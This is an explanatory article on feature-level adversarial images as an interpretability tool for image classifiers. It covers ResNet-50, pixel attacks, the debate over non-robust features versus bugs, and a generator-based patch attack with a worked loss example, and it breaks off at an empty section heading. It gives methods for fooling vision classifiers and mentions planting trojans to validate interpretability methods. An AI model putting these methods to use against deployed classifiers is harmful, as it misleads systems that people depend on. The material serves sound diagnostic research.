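# Feature-level adversarial images as a way to find out what image classifiers respond to

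## Image classifiers, their features and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "goldfish" or "toaster". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. No programmer chooses which patterns in a picture should count towards which category, so even the people who build a classifier do not know in detail what it responds to. Feature-level adversarial images are one way to find out. Each contains a visible pattern, usually made by an image-generating network, that pushes the classifier towards a particular wrong answer. A person who can describe the pattern can guess what the classifier associates with that answer, then test the guess with photographs of real objects.

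### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50, a network with fifty layers, is a common test subject for this kind of work. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the family it belongs to in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained its networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an annual object-recognition contest that also used ImageNet, began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. The 2012 version of the dataset has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and another 50,000 images for measuring accuracy.

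ResNet-50 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Every few layers, a shortcut adds earlier values back in, which makes a deep stack easier to train. The intermediate numbers are called the network's latents, or internal activations. Towards the end of the stack, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the positions leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the output of the penultimate layer, and the final layer receives no other information about the image.

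The last layer computes one score for each class, a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, if a classifier with three classes computes scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the powers of e are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8. The probabilities are then 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for fox.

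Training needs a measure of how wrong such an output is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. He and colleagues did this with batches of 256 images, for up to 600,000 rounds. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review of landmark designs, reports that ResNet-50's first answer was wrong on 20.74% of the validation images and that the right class was missing from its top five on 5.25%.

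A feature is a pattern in the input that a classifier can measure and use to predict a class. Formally, it is a function from images to numbers. Training favors any feature that helps reduce the loss. The shape of an ear could be a feature for "cat", and so could the texture of a sofa, if enough of the cats in the training set were lying on sofas.

Individual units in a network have no special status as its features, so a researcher cannot study the features simply by going through the units in turn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit and saw that the images had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a handwritten digit. The images that most strongly activated random mixtures of units looked just as coherent.

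### Adversarial examples as optimisation

The same paper reported a second finding, which became much better known. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly, and changed the pixel values so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The paper shows a random selection of these altered pictures, all of which AlexNet labelled as ostriches. An adversarial example is an input built or altered to make a model give a wrong answer that a human would not give.

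The method is training turned around. In training the images stay fixed and the weights change; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In a common form, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, f the classifier, t the class that the attacker wants and L the cross-entropy loss with t in the place of the correct answer. The expression ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Backpropagation supplies the direction for each pixel value, just as it does for each weight in training. The true class of x is the source class, t is the target class, and the probability that the classifier assigns to t is the target confidence.

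In the three-class example, let the source class be cat and the target class dog. Suppose the attacker finds a δ that lowers the cat score from 3 to 1.5 and raises the dog score from 1 to 2.5, while fox stays at 0. Softmax now gives 25% for cat, 69% for dog and 6% for fox. The target confidence rises from 11% to 69%, and the loss with respect to "dog" drops from 2.17 to 0.37.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that an almost invisible change can move the scores that far because many tiny effects add up. In a linear model, where each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the attacker can shift every value by ε in whichever direction helps. With n values, and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. The cat and dog scores in the example have to move by 3 points relative to each other. If pixel values run from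 0 to 1, ε is 0.01, and the dog and cat weights differ by 0.002 on average, then an image with 150,528 values gives a relative change of 0.01 × 0.002 × 150,528, or almost exactly 3 points. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. They showed that a single step of this kind, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights, fooled a wide variety of networks. It changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, with shifts no larger than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

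A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose one particular class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues computed a new δ for every photograph, but a universal attack uses the same change on any source image, and a class-universal attack uses the same change on any image of one source class. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one faint, untargeted pattern that changed the answer of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on 84% of the validation images. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made an attack that was both universal and targeted by letting the change be visible. They optimised a round sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, printed it, and laid it on a table next to a banana. The classifier VGG16 had classified the scene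 as "banana" with 97% confidence, and with the sticker in view it classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), also lists grey-box attacks, where the attacker knows the design but not the weights. One way to attack a black box is to develop the change on a network the attacker does have and then transfer it to the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their pattern for the network VGG-19 altered 58% of ResNet-152's answers, compared with 78% of VGG-19's own. People who want to diagnose a model usually have the model itself, so interpretation researchers normally assume white-box access.

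### Why pixel noise is hard to read

An adversarial example proves that a classifier can fail, but pixel-level attacks, which adjust pixel values directly, rarely show what the classifier got wrong. To a human, the change looks like random or faintly textured noise, even when magnified.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error of 1.6%. For a model this simple, the most damaging perturbation is known exactly. It is given by the sign of each weight, so it shows almost directly what the model has learned. Adding it raised the error to 99%, yet a person looking at the perturbation cannot see that it has anything to do with 3s and 7s. The noise may track patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see (non-robust features). Whether or not it does, a person cannot describe what it shows. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating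 Natural Adversarial Examples*, added the practical objection that a classifier in ordinary use is unlikely ever to meet such inputs.

Making the change visible does not solve the problem by itself. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) trained a patch using the method of Brown and colleagues. The patch was full of high-frequency patterns and contained no coherent objects.

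Animals offer a better model for feature-level adversarial images. The ringlet butterfly has eyespots on its wings that startle predators. The eyespots are easy to describe, and they work on many different observers, against many backgrounds and from many angles. The mimic octopus copies the banding of the banded sea snake, but not its shape. Casper and colleagues gave a photograph of a mimic octopus to a ResNet-50, which classified it as a sea snake. One photograph does not establish why, but it suggests the hypothesis that banding matters a great deal to the "sea snake" classification and body shape matters less. A researcher could test that with other banded things.

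Casper, Nadeau, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (NeurIPS 2022) drew two requirements from such cases for an attack that is meant to explain something. A human must be able to describe the pattern, and the pattern must be robust, meaning it keeps working when the source image, the position or the viewing conditions change. Otherwise the description might hold for only one picture. Ideally the pattern is also disguised, meaning it looks like something other than the target class when viewed alone. A patch that shows a fly would reveal little about why a classifier labels images as flies. But when coloured circles made the classifier label pictures of bees as flies, the group tried a traffic light, which had the same effect.

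### Image generators and the first attacks through them

Describable patterns are made with an image generator, a neural network that does the reverse of a classifier by turning a list of numbers into a picture. Many of the attacks use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which has two parts trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or real. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for them to be classified as real. The input numbers and the activations of the generator's layers are called its latents. A small change to a latent tends to change something a person would recognise, rather than scattering noise over the picture. Changes in early layers mostly affect objects and their shapes, while changes in late layers mostly affect materials, edges and colours.

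Researchers in this field first used generators to study classifiers, and only later to attack them. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) adjusted a generator's input until the image it produced strongly activated a chosen unit of an ImageNet classifier. The image for the "lawn mower" unit contained grass, which is some evidence that the classifier had learned to recognize lawn mowers partly by their setting.

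The attacks that followed mostly used small models and simple datasets. Zhao and colleagues searched the latents near a given image until the classifier's prediction changed, using handwritten digits and 64-by-64-pixel photographs of churches and towers. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used digits and faces and dropped the limit ε. Without that limit, an altered 3 may no longer be a 3, so they had five people label each image and took the majority vote as the true label. By this standard, 88.8% of their images succeeded against one defence with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, changed single attributes of a face, such as by adding eyeglasses, until a gender classifier's prediction changed.

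Casper and colleagues described this earlier work as small in scale, limited in robustness and not driven by interpretation. That is fair to most of it, with exceptions. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) worked at full ImageNet scale, altering the internal activations of BigGAN, a large GAN. In one example, the classifier labelled an image of a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted and the texture of the trees shifted. They aimed to measure robustness, and with so many changes at once it is hard to tell which one mattered.

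Zhao and colleagues wanted their adversarial examples to help people interpret classifiers, and noted that dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 could make a digit classifier label it a 3. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) went further in *xGEMs* and measured a bias. They trained one hair-colour classifier on ordinary data and another on faces where every black-haired person was a man and every blond person a woman. They then moved faces through a generator's latent space until the predicted hair colour flipped. The apparent gender also flipped in 43% of cases for the biased classifier, compared with 17% for the other.

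However, all three studies altered one image at a time. They gave no evidence that a change that worked on one image of a volcano would work on another, so they did not meet the second requirement. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) is a recent example of this general kind of latent search, and uses a method modelled on natural selection.

Casper and colleagues combined the attack with a procedure for checking what it seems to reveal. A researcher generates adversarial patterns that work across many images, looks in them for a motif that resembles a real object, and tests that interpretation by pasting a photograph of the object into ordinary pictures. Because human interpretation is slow and open to bias, the next step is to automate the search. A method can find plausible faults and still miss important ones, so researchers validate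 it by deliberately planting a fault, known as a trojan, in a model and checking whether the method leads people to it. Finally, they retrain the model on the images that fooled it, with the correct labels.

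## What small pixel changes exploit: non-robust features and model-specific bugs

An adversarial attack finds whatever change lowers its loss, regardless of why the change works. The classifier may respond to a pattern that does predict the target class in photographs, perhaps one too faint for people to see. Or it may respond because of an accident in its weights, which a second network trained on the same photographs would not share. An attack reveals almost nothing about what the network learned about the class unless it exploits a predictive pattern. The size of the change and the number of images it has to work on affect which of the two an attack is likely to exploit, and therefore limit what anyone can learn from it.

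### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that small pixel changes fool classifiers largely because ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. Their definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. They shift and scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and they write E for the average over images and their labels.

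- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero. The minimum runs over all the changes δ that the attacker may make to the image x.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

When the two classes are equally common, E[y · f(x)] is simply the correlation between the feature and the label.

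Suppose f is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 50. Its correlation with the label y, measured as the average of y · f(x), is 0.3. An attacker who can shift each pixel value by up to 0.01 does the most damage by moving every value the full 0.01 in whichever direction lowers y · f(x). This reduces y · f(x) by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 on every image, so the average falls from 0.3 to −0.2. The feature is useful but non-robust, because under attack it points to the wrong class more than to the right one.

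A feature with the same correlation but weights that sum to only 10 would lose 0.1 and keep 0.2. It is robust against this attacker, who would need to shift each value by more than 0.03 to push the correlation below zero. An attack with a tight limit on the change therefore tends to exploit non-robust features. Attacking robust features requires a larger change, which people are more likely to see.

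Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the loss. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises that loss.

### Three altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, which the definitions alone do not establish. They built training sets in which only some features still predicted the label, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and nine groups of animal classes from ImageNet.

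They built the "robustified" set with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, assuming that its penultimate layer computed mostly robust features. For each training image, say a frog, they picked another at random, say a ship. They adjusted the ship image's pixels over 1,000 steps to bring the robust network's penultimate activations close to those for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". Because the starting image was random, anything else left in it was unrelated to the label.

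For the "non-robust" set they did the same with a standard network in place of the robust one. The finished images mostly resembled their starting images, so a person would see something like a ship with the label "frog". The group then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way, and measured their accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
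|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original set, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Here ε is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel shifts. If a change of length 0.5 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value shifts by about 0.009.

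Ordinary training on the original photographs gave almost no protection, while the same training on the robustified ones gave a fair amount, so the difference must come from the images. A network trained only on the apparently mislabelled pictures of the non-robust set classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Those pictures must therefore contain something that predicts the labels and also occurs in real photographs, even though people cannot see it. Networks of other designs learned from the pictures too, so the pictures were not just a code for the first network's weights.

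In a further experiment, the group trained networks on adversarial examples. They altered each training photograph with a small targeted attack (ε = 0.5) on a standard network, then labelled it with the target class. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 63.3% and those trained with the fixed shift scored 43.7%. The figures for the animal groups were 87.9% and 64.4%.

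The fixed shift is the harder test because the visible features consistently go with the wrong label. A network that relied on them would learn to classify cats as deer and would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The 43.7% of correct answers must therefore come from features that the small attack had switched. The same network gave the shifted answer on only 16.2% of test images, so it had relied more on the invisible features than on the visible ones. The control used perturbations computed on a robust network instead. Training on those images gave 5.8% correct answers and 65.5% shifted ones, as expected if the perturbations no longer carried much predictive information.

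This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, then a change that switches those features will fool all of them. Among five network designs trained on the fixed-shift set, those that learned most from it were also the ones that attacks on a ResNet-50 fooled most often.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the altered, relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task, against 50%. They also tested ordinary and robust networks on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other corruptions that no attacker had designed. On the tissue slides, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from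 88.55% to 24.89%, while the robust network's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. They attribute the ordinary network's steeper fall to non-robust features, which is plausible, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

### Bugs and leaks: the Distill discussion

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published the exchange in August 2019. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019), two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiments and got them to work. No attempt at replication failed, though the participants still disagreed about what the results meant.

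In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features at all. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps along the gradient and trims the change whenever it exceeds ε. If the attack turns a dog into a "plane", some of those steps may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Blueness really does predict planes, so other networks would respond to it as well. Nakkiran trained ten more networks for the same task and added a second term to the loss:

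L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term is low when the network f under attack assigns the image to the target class t. The second is low when the ten other networks fᵢ still assign it to the true class y. On CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the ordinary attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its attacks transferred to a newly trained network. Nakkiran's version succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its attacks transferred.

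He then repeated the fixed-shift experiment. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferable ones classified 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. It had learned to use the visible features to label cats as deer, apparently because the perturbations contained no features it could learn from instead.

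Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which no fragile feature was available. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1) with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves this problem and withstands shifts of up to 0.9 in each pixel value. But he then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Shifts of 0.01 changed this network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting.

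In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a feature. They argued that removing bugs would not remove the problem, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since examples with no usable features did not transfer. The reply is fair, and a footnote in their original paper, citing Nakkiran's comment, now grants that bugs exist, though the title suggests otherwise. This concession matters for interpreting attacks, because an attack's success does not show whether it used a non-robust feature or a bug.

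Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different worry, that a new network could learn from faint traces of visible features. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small attack can move it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them before the attack and 0.1 after it. If the network learned from that shift, its accuracy would be weak evidence about invisible features.

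Goh tested this with ten provably robust features. A linear classifier limited to these features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set. He compared this with a total of 88%, although the original paper gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10. The leak is real by either figure, and it could be larger because Goh tried only linear features. The same classifier scored 6.81% on the fixed-shift set, which is below chance, so Goh found no evidence of a leak there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-shift set partly to rule out a leak. The medical results could also reflect a leak, since they come only from random targets.

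Nakkiran and Goh also criticized the definitions. Nakkiran called them vacuous, because for any robust feature it is possible to construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Goh pointed out that a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one would count as useful and non-robust. The original group replied by pointing to the fixed-shift experiment. An attack on such a mixture would switch only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the result would fail on ordinary photographs, but the networks in the experiment did not. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definitions can express, though nobody in the exchange offered a better definition.

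Eric Wallace, another commenter, showed that networks can also learn from other wrongly labelled data, such as a model's own training errors. His result raises the possibility that the new networks copy the old one through the labels it assigns. Such labels were not enough in Nakkiran's experiment, where networks trained on images with the attacked network's labels did not recover its behaviour.

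### Learning without labels

All these experiments used networks trained on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features also help with three methods in which a network first learns from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains the network to produce similar activations for two altered copies of one picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs.

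The lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.791 for robustified CIFAR-10 images and 0.307 for non-robust images. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

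This is good evidence that non-robust features are less general than robust ones, but weaker evidence that they are not "real". A method that learns without labels is unlikely to pick up a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting the label. Most classifiers that people want to diagnose did learn from labels, and they still use these patterns.

Li and colleagues also questioned the robustified set. A network trained on it was only 12.37% accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger group of attacks, with changes limited to 4/255 per pixel value. They took this as a sign that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust.

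### A test for telling bugs from features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to measure this distinction. They call an attack an adversarial bug if it does not add or remove a predictive feature of the data. They assume that networks with the same design and training, but different random starting weights, learn much the same features. An attack on one network that changes a predictive feature should therefore also change the other networks' answers, while an attack that uses a bug should leave those answers unchanged.

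The group trained four such networks alongside the one under attack and averaged their output probabilities. The score for an attack is

JS(F(x), F(x + δ)) / D

where F is the averaged output and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. D is the average distance between the outputs for unaltered pairs of images, one from the source class and one from the target class. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the altered image much as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 points to a bug.

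Computing the distance means subtracting the average entropy of the two sets of probabilities from the entropy of their average, then taking the square root. Suppose the four networks together give a photograph 90% for cat and 10% for dog. An attack makes the fifth network classify it as a dog, and the other four now give 30% for cat and 70% for dog. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0.544. If an unaltered photograph of a dog typically gets 10% for cat and 90% for dog, then D is 0.729 and the score is 0.75, so the attack mostly changed features of the data. If the four networks had moved only to 85% for cat and 15% for dog, the distance would be 0.064 and the score 0.09.

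Crawford and colleagues applied this to successful attacks on a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. With shifts of at most 1/255 per pixel value, 64.3% of the attacks scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the smallest changes mostly exploit bugs, while somewhat larger ones mostly switch non-robust features. The 0.10 cutoff was chosen for convenience, since the group expects real attacks to lie on a continuum.

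In another experiment, they made one set of adversarial examples with the ordinary attack and another with Nakkiran's non-transferable method, both with a limit of 16/255. They then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training the network. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary examples kept their target label, compared with only 3.9% of the non-transferable ones. Of the non-transferable examples, 85.7% went back to the correct label. Bugs seem to occupy narrow pockets, where almost any disturbance breaks the attack. Consistent with this, sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that avoids sharp changes in the loss, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not make the network's features any harder to switch.

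Crawford and colleagues also found that models trained on robustified sets are weak mainly because attacks can still switch features of the data. In their replication, ordinary training on the robustified set gave 2.0% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that strength scored below 0.10, so few of them relied on model-specific bugs.

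The group proposes that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones. A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images can then learn the non-robust features without learning the combination. To check this, they constructed the images again using activations from the newly trained network. The new images looked like their starting images, as in the non-robust set. If this explanation is right, the gap shows that a dataset cannot force a network to compute its features in a particular way. Li and colleagues suggested instead that the gap shows robust features leave some further weakness undefended.

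The test covers only small images (CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers), and the comparison networks all have the same design as the attacked network. A pattern that every network of that design responds to would count as a feature of the data even if the design had produced it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares such cases to lens flares, which come from the camera rather than the scene but can still help with prediction.

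### From one image to many

These results suggest but do not prove that an attack optimised over many images and transformations should exploit features of the data more than quirks of one model. Casper and colleagues average their loss over source images, transformations and, for patches, positions. A change that works only on one exact arrangement of pixels hardly lowers this average. If bugs mostly fail after a small crop or rotation, as Crawford and colleagues found, exploiting them would do little to lower it.

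The most direct evidence on the "many images" half of this inference is mixed. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used ten groups of ImageNet classes to compare small changes computed for a single image with ones computed to work on a whole batch. The batch changes were easier to interpret. When magnified, they showed shapes like birds, dogs' heads and the outlines of cars, and the most recognisable regions had the strongest effect on the classifier. They also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas the effect of single-image changes dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

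The batch versions carried less of the information that networks can learn from than the single-image changes did. In the random-target experiment, single-image changes gave an accuracy of 74.5% on ordinary test images, and the main set of batch versions gave 23.2%. Accuracy fell as the batch size increased, from 57.4% with 8 images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. The batch versions also transferred less often to other networks.

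The signal may be weaker because a single fixed change cannot adapt to each picture and so switches fewer non-robust features. Bugs would not be needed to explain that. The poorer transfer is harder to dismiss as evidence of bugs, because by Crawford and colleagues' reasoning, transfer should be poorer if more of the effect is specific to the individual network. However, Park and colleagues kept their changes small, and a visible patch can alter robust features that a small change cannot. A patch should therefore be tested on other networks to find out whether it reflects the data or one model, since the way it was optimised does not show this.

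Averaging over many images and positions does not guarantee a readable pattern either. Casper and colleagues trained a pixel-level patch this way, and it was still incoherent. To get a pattern that people can describe, the attacker has to restrict the search to such patterns, and an image generator is one way to do that.

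## Generating a visible adversarial feature and checking that it is robust

Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021), in *One Thing to Fool Them All*, imposed that restriction by changing the activations inside a trained image generator instead of an image's pixels. This was the first version of the work on robust feature-level adversaries. The 2022 version kept the method and added more comparisons.

The generator, BigGAN, takes random numbers and a class, such as "crane", and builds a picture through a series of blocks. Partway through, the picture is a coarse grid with many numbers, called channels, at each position. The attacker adds a change δ to the output of one block and runs the remaining blocks as usual, which tends to produce a recognisable change rather than noise.

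Only δ changes during training, while the weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed. For a patch, each training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the generator with the current δ to get a square picture, and shrinks it to the size of the patch.
2. It distorts the patch at random, for example by rotating or blurring it.
3. It pastes the result at a random position into each of a batch of source images.
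4. It runs the classifier on these images and calculates the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target class.
5. It enlarges the patch again, gives it to other networks that measure how realistic and how well disguised it is, and adds their scores to the loss.
6. It uses backpropagation to find how each number in δ affects the total, and moves δ a little in the direction that lowers it.

The last step needs gradients through all the earlier ones, so the resizing, distorting and pasting must be differentiable. The attacker also needs the classifier's weights, the generator, and the discriminator from the generator's training.

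### Where the change goes

A patch attack pastes a generated square into a natural photograph, whereas a region attack alters a whole scene that the generator has made. The attacker picks a random square of positions in the grid and replaces all the channels there with learned values. The generator's remaining blocks then blend the new content into the scene. The altered part of the finished picture is not exactly square, because BigGAN's self-attention layer lets distant positions influence each other. The blending is an advantage, but the source images all come from the generator, so a successful region attack is not yet evidence about real photographs.

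A generalised patch lets an attacker reuse the result of a region attack in other pictures. To make one, the program takes the absolute difference between the original and altered images at each pixel, smooths the differences with a Gaussian filter, and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that leaves about 5,000 pixels, in a shape that depends on where the image changed. The attacker can then paste this patch anywhere in any photograph.

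Casper and colleagues also tried channel attacks, which alter a quarter of the channels at every position in the grid. This is like changing only the red values of a photograph, except that a generator's channel may control something like fur or foliage. These attacks mostly changed textures. They were very easy to make for a single image, but the group struggled to make universal ones and settled for attacks that worked across generated images of one source class. Even then, they showed the best five of sixteen attempts. A texture that covers the whole scene is also harder to test with a real object than a patch, because there is nothing to cut out and paste.

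### The loss

The quantity that training minimises is

E[ L(f(A(x, δ, s, p)), t) + R(A(x, δ, s, p)) ]

where s is a random distortion, p a random position, and A the finished image with the adversarial feature in it. The symbols x, f, t and L mean the same as in the pixel-level attack, and the average E is now over source images, distortions and positions. Region attacks have no separate position to average over, since the feature is part of the scene.

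Unlike the pixel-level attacks, this one has no limit ε on the size of the change. The limit is on how much of the image or latent the attacker may alter. With nothing else to restrain it, a large δ can push the generator into producing things that no longer look like anything, and the regulariser R is there to prevent this. For a patch it has four terms, each with its own weight:

R(a) = w₁ V(P(a)) + w₂ ln(1 + exp(−D(P(a)))) + w₃ H(f′(P(a))) − w₄ L(f′(P(a)), t)

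P(a) is the patch, cut out of the finished image a and enlarged.

- V is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises speckled patterns and favours smooth ones.
- D is the discriminator's score, which is high for pictures that resemble real photographs. The second term is the logistic loss for classifying the patch as fake, so it is small when the patch looks real.
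- H is the entropy of the probabilities from an auxiliary classifier f′. It is low when f′ assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so it favours patches that show one recognisable thing.
- The last term subtracts the auxiliary classifier's loss with respect to the target. The total falls as f′ finds the patch less like the target class.

Together, the last two terms favour a patch that looks like some definite class other than the target. The optimisation determines this disguise class, not the attacker. The last term also has no lower limit. Reducing the auxiliary classifier's probability for the target from 1% to 0.01% lowers the term by 4.6 times its weight, although a person would see no difference between the two patches. If the weight is too large, the optimisation can therefore keep reducing this probability instead of fooling the classifier being attacked.

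### One patch in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the target is "pufferfish" and there are two candidate patches. The first looks like a crane. When it is pasted into two source images, the target confidences are 40% and 10%, so the average loss is (0.916 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.609. When the auxiliary classifier is shown only the patch, it gives 80% for crane, 15% for heron and 5% for pufferfish. The second patch looks like a pufferfish. Its target confidences in the two images are 60% and 30%, and the auxiliary classifier gives it 90% for pufferfish and 5% each for crane and heron. Both patches have an average total variation of 0.08 per pixel and a discriminator score of 0.5.

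| Term | Weight | Crane-like patch | Pufferfish-like patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the source images | 1 | 1.609 | 0.857 |
| Total variation | 5 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Discriminator loss | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Entropy of the patch alone | 0.5 | 0.613 | 0.394 |
| Loss for "pufferfish", patch alone | −0.4 | 2.996 | 0.105 |
| Weighted total | | 1.35 | 1.65 |

The optimisation selects the crane-like patch even though it fools the classifier less. If the weight on the last term were −0.2 instead of −0.4, the totals would be 1.95 and 1.67, and the optimisation would select the patch that simply shows a pufferfish. The balance between effect and disguise therefore depends on this weight, which the attacker sets by hand.

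The example also shows why averaging the loss favours universal patches. Because the loss is logarithmic, a given rise in confidence reduces it most on images where the patch still fails. Raising the lower of the crane-like patch's two confidences from 10% to 20% would reduce the average loss by 0.35, while raising the higher one from 40% to 50% would reduce it by only 0.11.

### Choices and their costs

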